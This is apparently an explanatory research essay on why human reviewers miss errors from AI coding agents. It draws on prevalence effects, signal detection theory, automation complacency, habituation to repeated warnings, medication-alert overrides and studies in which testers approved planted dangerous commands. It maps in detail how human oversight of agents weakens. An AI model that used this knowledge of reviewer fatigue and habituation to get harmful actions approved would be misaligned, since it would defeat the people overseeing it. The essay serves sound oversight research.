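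Overall waiting times at this company are misleading. The slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025. He and colleagues found that this figure then fell because more changes were bypassing careful review. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it was still about 73 hours in 2026, up from about 63 before the surge.

Reviewers gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 300 open-source projects, reports 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The thinning of review at the company therefore seems to have come from the volume of work rather than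 from indifference to AI-written code.

In a much larger study, a working paper of November 2026, the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that after a firm adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. Comments per change also rose, by 38.6%, which is hard to reconcile with widespread rubber-stamping. Woodruff, a software developer, withdrew the claim he had made two days earlier that most teams were rubber-stamping.

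The formula for time per decision suggests why the results differ. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms increased the labour they put into review by 43.4%, slightly more than the 35.7% growth in pull requests. Reviewing time per pull request therefore rose by about 6% (1.434/1.357), because these firms raised *T* along with *n*. A firm can probably do that when *n* grows by a third, but it is much harder when *n* triples. A firm also cannot solve this quickly by hiring, because reviewers need to know the code, as they already did in 82.8% of the reviews Chen and Stratton studied. Discipline may matter too, since Woodruff suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics, as all of these did, are more disciplined than most.

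Neither study found an obvious rise in damage. Chen and Stratton saw no significant change in bug reports. At the company with the target, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues caution that such measures miss many defects and outages, and code that becomes harder to maintain.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over checking AI-written code, because mandatory human review delays delivery and gives only an appearance of assurance. Woodruff thinks the delay is a sign that review works. Firms opened about 36% more pull requests but finished only about 14% more tasks, with no increase in reported bugs, and he infers that reviewers were catching bad changes and sending them back. Some of that gap may instead be work still waiting for review.

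Woodruff also expects the pressure to grow. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will rise 58% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and 341% if review speeds up as much as coding does. A firm could pursue the larger increase by helping people understand changes faster or by having them approve changes they do not understand. Either approach would shorten the time to approval. How much harm the second would do depends on *s*, which none of these studies measured.

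## Why reviewers miss errors when errors are rare

A reviewer with plenty of time can still have a low detection rate, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where people look for a target among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an early artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

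People can be much more likely to miss a target when it is extremely rare. Two researchers at Duke University analysed about 200 million trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search X-rays of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had little practice with them. A coding agent's reviewer could have the same difficulty with a rare kind of error, even if errors in general are fairly common. If 1% of the agent's actions are bad but only one in 10,000 leaks a password, the reviewer gets little practice at spotting leaks.

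### How rarity changes the threshold for rejecting an action

A low *s* can mean that a reviewer can't tell bad actions from good ones, or that they need a lot of evidence before they reject anything. Signal detection theory separates the two. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) explains the theory for clinical researchers. Suppose each action seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Bad actions seem more suspicious on average, but some good ones seem worse than some bad ones. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion for bad actions and for good ones, in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer starts to reject.

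Moving the criterion raises or lowers *s* and *f* together. A reviewer who loses sensitivity does worse on at least one of the two without a matching gain on the other. Sensitivity can be calculated from the detection rate and the false rejection rate:

*d*′ = *z*(*s*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The careful reviewer in the earlier example, with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, has a *d*′ of about 2.9. After becoming careless, with *s* = 0.3 and *f* = 0.01, the same person has a *d*′ of about 1.8. If only the criterion had moved, *s* would have been 0.73 when *f* was 0.01. The further fall to 0.3 means the reviewer was extracting less information from each action.

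The theory also gives the best criterion for a given level of sensitivity. An ideal observer rejects an action when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad action as from a good one, where:

β = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (stakes on a good action / stakes on a bad action)

The stakes are the difference in value between deciding correctly and deciding wrongly. If they are the same for good and bad actions, the threshold β rises from 1 to 99 as the share of bad actions, *p*, falls from 50% to 1%.

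For a reviewer with a *d*′ of 2.9 and equal stakes, the ideal *s*, the share of bad actions caught, falls from 93% to 46% when bad actions become rare. This reduces the total number of mistakes, even though it sounds like negligence. Among 10,000 actions of which 100 are bad, a reviewer using the old threshold would miss 7 bad actions and block about 710 good ones, while a reviewer using the new threshold would miss 54 and block 12.

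Equal stakes are a poor assumption for an agent that can delete a database. If approving a bad action does 99 times as much harm as blocking a good one, the difference in harm offsets the rarity and β returns to 1. Rarity therefore justifies a low *s* only when approving a bad action does little harm.

People take stakes into account, but imperfectly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets helped people detect them, though prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. Locke and Robinson note that people often adjust their criterion less than an ideal observer would. If reviewers do the same, they may not become suspicious enough when an agent moves from editing drafts to making payments.

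### Feedback, early quitting and mind wandering

There is strong evidence that rarity moves the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which targets appeared in 1–30% of trials with one in which they appeared in 40–60%. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one. This shift was very large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity did not reliably change.

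The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback teaches people how rare targets are, because it mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore overstate how large the effect is in workplaces where people seldom learn whether they were right. The average may also be too high because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2–5% of trials, so the analysis provides less evidence about error rates below 1%.

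Developers get a kind of feedback when they approve a command, since it usually runs and nothing breaks. This could teach them that bad actions are rare, much as feedback does in laboratory experiments. But when a wrong approval causes harm that stays hidden, the same feedback makes the approval look correct.

Some misses happen because people stop looking too soon. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking study in which people had never looked at 76% of the targets they missed. Their own experiment shows that early quitting can't be the whole explanation. Some participants watched letters drift across a screen and pressed a key only when they saw a target, so they couldn't end a search early. The prevalence effect was about as large for them as for people searching still images.

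People may also miss rare targets because they press the usual key by reflex. In one study, this prevalence effect disappeared when participants could correct their previous answer. But according to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, later research found that this option made little difference when the search was difficult. An undo button may therefore help reviewers who click too fast, but not those who never understood the command.

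A newer explanation is that rare targets make the task boring, so people's attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people each looked for a T among L shapes in 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other, and nobody received feedback. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task.

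In trials with a target, the low-prevalence group's minds wandered more often, and people whose minds wandered missed more targets. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, prevalence added little to their predictions of who would miss a target. Dewis and colleagues still conclude that rarity probably has some direct effect, partly because the models fitted the data almost equally well. The experimenters relied on self-reports of mind wandering and did not control it, so the evidence that it caused the misses is indirect.

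This account is hard to reconcile fully with the meta-analysis. Distraction should make people worse at telling targets from distractors, and mind wandering did increase both false alarms and misses, yet Caruso and colleagues found no reliable change in sensitivity. Both mechanisms may operate, in proportions that depend on how long and how dull the task is. The difference matters for overseeing agents because a reviewer who has raised the criterion for flagging an error may respond to better information about the stakes, while one whose mind is wandering needs a break or a different job.

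### From suitcases to shell commands

Like baggage screeners, people who approve an agent's actions see a long series of harmless items that call for the same response, and occasionally a dangerous one. Expertise in the task may not protect them much, since Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professional radiologists or security officers in how far the criterion moved. An experienced engineer should have a higher *d*′ than a beginner, but may become just as reluctant to reject actions when errors are rare.

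Other features of visual search carry over less well to code review. In most of these experiments, people knew what the target looked like, and it was visible if they looked in the right place. A code reviewer often doesn't know what kind of error to expect, and if the dangerous part is in a script that the permission prompt doesn't show, the reviewer can't find it by searching the prompt. Reviewers also have to work out what the code will do when it runs, and they can read every line and still reach the wrong conclusion.

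Deciding whether an action is too risky may be less like visual search than like sorting ambiguous cases into categories, where rarity can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged items one at a time without feedback. As one category became rarer, people began to include milder examples in it. A reviewer who seldom sees a dangerous command might likewise start to object to slightly untidy ones. When related experiments added feedback on accuracy, people instead became more reluctant to report the rare category, as in visual search. Whether rarity makes an agent's reviewer more or less likely to object may therefore depend on how often they learn that an approval was right or wrong.

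Studies of reading show that people can miss many errors even when errors are common. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in about a quarter of the judgments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct judgments. This gives a *d*′ of only about 1.1, so the main problem was probably that the errors were hard to recognise. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who check a computer-use agent's trace also miss small but consequential errors. Visual search studies give good reason to expect a low *s* when *p* is low, but *s* may not fall by the same amount in code review as it does in visual search when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%.

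### Complacency about reliable machines

The prevalence effect can arise even when people have no machine to trust, such as when they search for the letter T on a screen. Automation complacency occurs when people don't sufficiently check a machine that has been reliable. This complacency depends on what they believe about the machine and what else they have to do.

The first experimental evidence came from a 1993 flight simulation, described in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017). Participants caught more than 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves. When automation monitored the engines while participants steered and managed fuel by hand, they caught far fewer of the automation's failures. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

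Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, report that people doing several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. In another experiment they cite, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Two research teams tried and failed to prevent complacency by moving the monitoring task to the centre of the screen.

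These results suggest that a developer running several agents is more likely to miss errors than one watching a single agent, even if both see the same prompts. They also suggest that a more prominent prompt may not help much while the developer is also attending to other work.

It is unclear whether complacency involves mind wandering. Gouraud and colleagues suspect that people who trust a machine start thinking about unrelated matters. But *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, a small experiment with 16 people, found that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability. A developer who misses an error may instead be concentrating on another task.

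Making the agent less reliable is a poor solution, because an unreliable aid can make people perform worse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier work suggesting that people with an aid that is right less than about 70–75% of the time may do worse than people with no aid. In their own experiment, students sorted shapes with help from an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. With the 50% aid, they took longer to answer correctly than when they worked alone. Reviewers also have to spend more time correcting proposals from an agent that is often wrong.

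### When a check is worth its cost

Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that it may be rational to pay less attention to a reliable machine. A check pays for itself only if the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

*p* × *s* × loss > cost of the check

Here *s* is the detection rate of a proper check. If a check takes one minute, catches 80% of bad actions and saves an hour's work each time it catches one, it saves time on average when *p* is above about 2.1%. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same check saves time only if a missed error would waste more than 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. The rule leaves out the harm from blocking good actions, which would make checking worthwhile less often.

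A low *s* also makes checking less worthwhile, so skipping an uninformative prompt may be a reasonable choice and not a failure of discipline.

Reviewers can usually choose how long to check as well as whether to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice by assuming that an error, if there is one, takes *m* minutes to find on average. The chance of finding it within *t* minutes is then:

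*s* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

Each extra minute finds less than the one before. The best time to stop is when another minute would prevent just one minute of expected loss. If catching an error saves *L* minutes, that happens when:

*p* × *e*^(−*t*/*m*) = *m*/*L*

The left side is the share of all actions that are bad and still get through. The right side does not contain *p*. So as long as checking is worthwhile, a reviewer who spends the best amount of time on it lets through the same number of errors however good the AI is. In Lijo's example, *m* is 5 minutes and *L* is 590 minutes, which gives the following results for 10,000 actions.

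| Error rate (*p*) | Best checking time | Detection rate (*s*) | Errors getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

In this model, a better AI at first only saves the reviewer time. The number of errors that get through stays constant until the error rate *p* falls below about 0.85%, where the reviewer stops checking altogether, and only then does it fall. A detection rate of 15% can therefore result from a sensible decision. The exact pattern depends on Lijo's assumption about how long errors take to find, and under other assumptions the number that get through is not constant.

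The model also makes the strong assumption that the reviewer knows *p*. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are will check too little. In Lijo's example, when errors are common enough for both reviewers to check, this mistake saves about 12 minutes per task up front but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Believing that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only about 7 minutes, so a reviewer who is unsure of *p* does better to overestimate it.

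Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer checking AI-written financial briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This supports the logic of the model, but human reviewers may behave differently.

A reviewer's rational choice may also be bad for everyone else. If the developer in the one-minute example would bear only a tenth of the loss from a bad action, checking is worthwhile for them only when *p* is above about 21%, but the customers who bear the rest would want a check at 2.1%.

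An employer can try to use pay to encourage careful checking, but that becomes harder as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this problem a human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a firm can't see whether a reviewer checked an action, so it pays a bonus whenever the final result is correct. A check raises the chance of a correct result only by the error rate times the share of errors that checks catch. If checks catch 80% of errors, a one-minute check is worthwhile to the reviewer only if the bonus is at least 125 minutes' pay when 1% of actions are wrong, or 1,250 minutes' pay when 0.1% are. The firm would owe this bonus for almost every action, since nearly all are correct anyway. An employer can reward checking more directly by adding known bad items to the queue as test cases.

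### Whether better agents make oversight worse

Greater accuracy makes oversight worse in the sense that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, but it often doesn't let more errors through. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 30% as a result. Among 10,000 actions, the old agent makes 100 errors and the reviewer misses 20. The new agent makes 10 and the reviewer misses 7. Even if the reviewer stopped reading, 10 errors would get through, half as many as before.

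The result depends on what share of the old agent's errors the reviewer caught. If they had caught 95%, only 5 errors would have got through, and the more accurate agent would have let slightly more through. In general, the number of missed errors per action is *p*(1 − *s*), where *p* is the agent's error rate and *s* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. A more accurate agent increases this number only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

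In experiments, a better AI has sometimes led people to make worse decisions, but not always. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés. Big Think reports that recruiters with a higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the AI blindly and did worse than those with a lower-quality one. But in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people performed better when the automation was more reliable.

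Some economists have considered keeping AI less reliable on purpose. Wharton says rational leaders may prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a similar argument that firms may hold back investment in reliability when they need people to keep gathering information. With the error rates above, this would be a mistake, because 20 errors get through with the less reliable agent instead of 7. Limiting reliability makes more sense where people have important information that the AI lacks and would stop gathering it if the AI were usually right.

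These figures stop being reassuring if people use the better agent much more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so that harmful approvals rise by half. In the earlier example, reviewers miss 7 of the better agent's errors in 10,000 actions. An organisation that responded to the agent's reliability by giving it three times as much work would have 21 missed errors in 30,000 actions, slightly more than it had before.

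It also fails when the errors that remain are the expensive ones. Suppose one of the old agent's 100 errors would destroy a company's only backup, at a cost of $1 million, and the other 99 would cost $100 each. The new agent avoids 90 of the $100 errors but still makes the $1 million one. If the detection rate falls from 80% to 30% for every kind of error, the expected loss rises from about $202,000 to about $701,000, even though the number of missed errors falls from 20 to 7. The overall error rate is then a poor guide to how closely a reviewer should check, because almost all of the expected loss comes from one action in 10,000.

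A second reviewer may help less than it seems. If two people each catch 30% of errors and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 51%. If they miss the same errors, they still catch only 30%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that rarity can push everyone who labels the same kind of data towards the same mistakes, which combining their answers does not cancel out. But Kunar and colleagues cite experiments in which a second reader did reduce the prevalence effect. A second approval would raise the chance of catching the error that destroys the backup by 0 to 21 percentage points, provided that neither reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking.

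## How repeated prompts lose their effect

People can miss even common bad actions because they stop reading requests that all look alike. This is an effect of habituation, in which a response weakens as a stimulus is repeated. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe habituation as learning to ignore irrelevant stimuli and distinguish it from tiredness in the senses or muscles.

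A developer would become habituated to permission prompts in roughly this way. They read the first prompt because it is new. The next few look the same and concern harmless commands, so reading them changes nothing. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory that the brain unconsciously compares each new prompt with a mental model of the earlier ones, and that a match weakens the response. Soon the developer recognises the box and clicks "approve" before reading the command. Eventually they do the same with similar boxes they have never seen before.

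Responses to repeated prompts can become automatic. In a 2013 experiment that Vance and colleagues cite, people saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% noticed immediately.

### What happens in the brain

Vance and colleagues scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eye movements on five consecutive days. Participants rated the severity of 40 security warnings, each of which appeared four times a day. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed appearance each time, for example by turning red or jiggling.

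Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as the warnings repeated. The average number of points where people's eyes stopped also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. By the study's estimates, people lost about 0.25 stops with each repetition, or roughly 0.76 over a day's four showings, and regained 0.37 overnight, so about half of each day's loss carried over to the next. By the fifth day, the brain scans showed no significant overnight recovery.

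People stopped less often in response to repeated warnings as the day went on. Changing a warning's appearance slowed this decline by about a third, but did not prevent it or improve the overnight recovery.

Alarming content does not seem to stop people from getting used to a warning. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, showed 22 people security warnings and ordinary software screens six times each. Some brain areas responded more strongly to the warnings, but their response fell at a similar rate for both. An earlier brain-scanning study, cited by Korka, Salehzadeh Niksirat and Cherubini (2023) in *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings*, found a larger fall for warnings.

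These experiments measured attention, and the participants' decisions had no consequences. Someone who only glances at a familiar warning could still respond correctly because they already know what it means.

### A three-week test of permission warnings

Vance and colleagues tested whether decisions get worse too. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it each weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told participants to refuse any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

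The 102 people in the analysis saw 7,248 warnings, or about five each per weekday. Among those whose warnings always looked the same, the detection rate *s*, which is the share of risky apps they rejected, fell from 87% to 55%. The share that got through more than tripled, from 13% to 45%. When the warning's appearance kept changing, *s* fell only to 76%.

The study's statistical model gives a rough idea of the decline for unchanging warnings. If *n* is the number of warnings a person has already seen, then, ignoring breaks:

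ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) ≈ 2.08 − 0.027*n*

This formula puts *s* at 89% at the start, 78% after 30 warnings and 55% after 70, about as many as the average participant saw. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* notes that habituation normally levels off, so the formula should not be extended to a developer's thousandth prompt. Breaks helped here too, as the odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high when the warning came after a break of a day or more, though this estimate is imprecise.

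The prevalence effect can't explain the decline, since 37% of the warnings listed a risky permission, and volume can't either, since participants saw only five warnings a day. But participants may have learned that the danger wasn't real, because installing a risky app never harmed them. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that both groups had the same experience and the group with changing warnings stayed more careful. This is good evidence that habituation caused the difference between the groups, but weaker evidence about what caused the fall from 87% to 76% in the group with changing warnings.

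### How the habit spreads

People can habituate to a warning before they first see it. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click "continue" on a notice reporting their score. A security warning replaced this notice after either the first picture or the fifteenth, by which time the person had dismissed 14 notices.

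One warning, a request for the user's location, looked much like the score notice. The study's estimates imply that about 25% of people accepted the request when it came first, and about 46% after 14 notices. Acceptance of a similar-looking request to install a browser add-on rose from about 25% to 39%. There was no reliable change in acceptance of two messages that looked different. These also asked for different things, and few people accepted them even at the start, so appearance may not be the only reason for the difference.

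Tiredness probably wasn't the cause, because participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of the warning reacted to it no faster after 14 notices than after none. However, the researchers concede that people may have responded faster partly because they had become absorbed in the task or learned where to click.

A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It concludes that habituation to routine notifications can spread to warnings even when a person can consciously tell them apart, and that making the two look different or require different responses reduces the spread. If a coding agent uses the same approval box for a test run and a database deletion, a developer may approve the deletion as automatically as the test run, despite knowing the difference.

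### Why doctors dismiss most medication alerts

Hospitals have recorded far more responses to repeated alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order and shows an alert if it finds a possible problem, such as an allergy or an excessive dose. Going ahead with the order anyway is called overriding the alert.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) covers 18 months of orders in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Doctors overrode 65,616 of 102,887 alerts, or 63.8%. The alerts appeared as a line of text beside the order and did not block it.

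Junior doctors (residents) saw about 260 alerts each and overrode 64% of them, while senior faculty saw about 17 each and overrode 56%. Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would differences in experience or in the kinds of orders each group enters. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) also distinguishes desensitisation to a repeated alert from mental overload, which could make doctors override alerts they have never seen before.

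The override rate was even higher for drug interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors overrode 6,551 of 7,098 alerts in 2020, or 92%. For a third of the overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient, and for about a quarter, they said the patient had already tolerated the combination. They gave no reason for 13%. The study did not track patient outcomes, so it can't show how many of the overrides were mistakes.

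Many overrides are correct. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%. In the studies that assessed appropriateness, experts approved of 29% to 100% of overrides overall. Overrides of allergy alerts were usually appropriate (63–100%), but the appropriate share for drug interaction alerts ranged from 0% to 95%. Differences in the hospitals' software and the studies' criteria probably account for some of this spread.

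### Whether doctors also dismiss the important alerts

Doctors may be missing many important alerts even if most of their overrides are appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, of which doctors accepted 40%. Reviewers examined 496 of the overrides and judged 68% of them appropriate. If that share applied to all the overrides, doctors would have accepted 40 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismissed 19. Even if all 40 accepted alerts were important, doctors would have heeded only 40 of 59 important alerts, or 68%. If only 10 of the accepted alerts were important, they would have heeded 10 of 29, or 34%. The real figures may be better, because the reviewed overrides came from the doctors who overrode alerts most often.

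To calculate *s* directly, someone has to judge the accepted alerts as well. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) did this in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*. Three clinicians reviewed the medical records behind 382 alerts from an emergency department in Seoul. They judged only 28 of the alerts relevant to the patient. Leaving out six cases in which they could not judge the doctor's response, the results were:

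| | Doctor changed the order | Doctor overrode the alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant alert** | 13 | 15 |
| **Irrelevant alert** | 8 | 340 |

Park and colleagues judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but the doctors wrongly dismissed 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. A doctor who ignored every alert would have responded correctly about 93% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless for judging whether the alerts prevented harm.

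In the notation used for agents, *s* was 46% (13 of 28) and the false rejection rate *f* was about 2% (8 of 348), which gives a sensitivity, *d*′, of about 1.9. The doctors could distinguish relevant alerts from irrelevant ones fairly well, but they needed strong evidence before they changed an order.

These numbers are rough. With only 28 relevant alerts, the true *s* could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. Park and colleagues also selected alerts that doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant, and less on which responses were appropriate.

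The review of records also showed that many apparent rejections were temporary. The computer log classed 182 of the 382 alerts as leading to a changed order, but in at least 155 of those cases the doctor prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours. An override rate based on logs alone, without checking for repeat orders, may therefore be too low.

Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at harm, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events. Poly and colleagues cite a rate of 16.5 actual or potential adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. An override rate of 50% could therefore be far more harmful than a rate of 90%, if the 50% included most of the serious warnings and the 90% were all irrelevant alerts.

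### From medication alerts to permission prompts

People probably habituate to permission prompts too, since these appear far more often than the five warnings a day in the app-store experiment. The wording of each prompt changes with the command, but this may not help much. The app-store warnings also listed different permissions each time, and people still became careless when the warning box looked the same.

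The rates at which doctors override alerts do not carry over to permission prompts. An alert appears when software detects a possible problem, so it gives the doctor some reason to look again. Many permission prompts appear for every action of a given type, such as every shell command, so they show the developer what type of action the agent is about to take but not whether that particular action is suspicious.

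In the Seoul records, Yoo and colleagues counted 748,339 medication orders, about one in seven of which triggered an alert. If the hospital had required confirmation for every order, doctors would have faced about seven times as many requests. If 7.3% of alerts were relevant, as in the sample that Park and colleagues examined, and all the orders without alerts were safe, only about 1% of the confirmation requests would concern a real problem. Doctors would have even less reason to read each one, and the prevalence effect would make problems harder to notice.

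A doctor who overrides a drug alert is relying on their own judgment, having usually examined the patient and chosen the drug before the alert appeared. A developer who approves a command is instead accepting the agent's choice, perhaps without having thought about it themselves. Trust in the software therefore works against habituation in doctors, who override fewer alerts, but adds to it in developers, who approve commands more readily.

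In both jobs, the careless response is also the convenient one, because overriding an alert lets the doctor finish the order and approving a prompt lets the agent continue. Rejecting a command stops the agent, and the developer may have to work out what it should do instead. If the agent then proposes a similar command, an impatient developer may approve it, much as the doctors in Seoul reissued their original orders.

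Some designers try to limit habituation by not interrupting people. Partly for this reason, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a tool that flags worrying chatbot replies but never blocks the conversation. Approval prompts can't work this way because the agent has to wait for an answer before it acts. A quieter alert also doesn't guarantee attention, since doctors in Seoul overrode most alerts even though the alerts didn't interrupt them.

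## What studies of coding and computer-use agents show

Many developers turn off repetitive approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product by default asked users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of them on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it next stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

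### Less scrutiny, or a different kind

These figures could reflect a loss of scrutiny. In an auto-approved session, nobody sees a harmful command before it runs, and interrupting an agent after it has deleted a file is too late. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes, and few users probably watched those throughout.

Anthropic favors the interpretation that experienced users change how they oversee the agent, watching it and stepping in when it needs redirecting rather than approving each step. On this view, people need to be in a position to intervene, but a law requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

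The rise in interruptions partly supports this view. Developers who have turned prompts off can't correct the agent by rejecting a prompt, so they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions would therefore rise with auto-approval even if nobody watched more closely. Auto-approval rose from 20% to 40% of sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns, auto-approval could explain the whole increase only if users interrupted about 21% of auto-approved turns and 1% of the others (0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and 0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9). A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably do watch somewhat more actively.

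How often people interrupt an agent also depends on how often it makes mistakes. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff may have been just as vigilant as before but had less to correct.

Many interruptions have little to do with safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Risky commands may be rarer, but the number of interruptions is still a poor measure of how many risky commands people stop.

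The survey also gives some reason to doubt that developers make up for lost approvals in other ways. Those who gave agents more autonomy were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. When they did get approval requests, they tended to approve more of them without close review.

Heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start, rather than changing their behaviour with experience. Anthropic's comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

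### How many dangerous commands people catch

An Anthropic experiment published in August 2026 gives a detection rate, *s*, which the studies above do not. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's AI reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous.

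The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains few of the misses. Of every 100 dangerous commands, testers approved about 83 early in a session and 95 late in one. Most testers apparently weren't reading closely even at the start. They may have learned to click through prompts in their own jobs, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own code.

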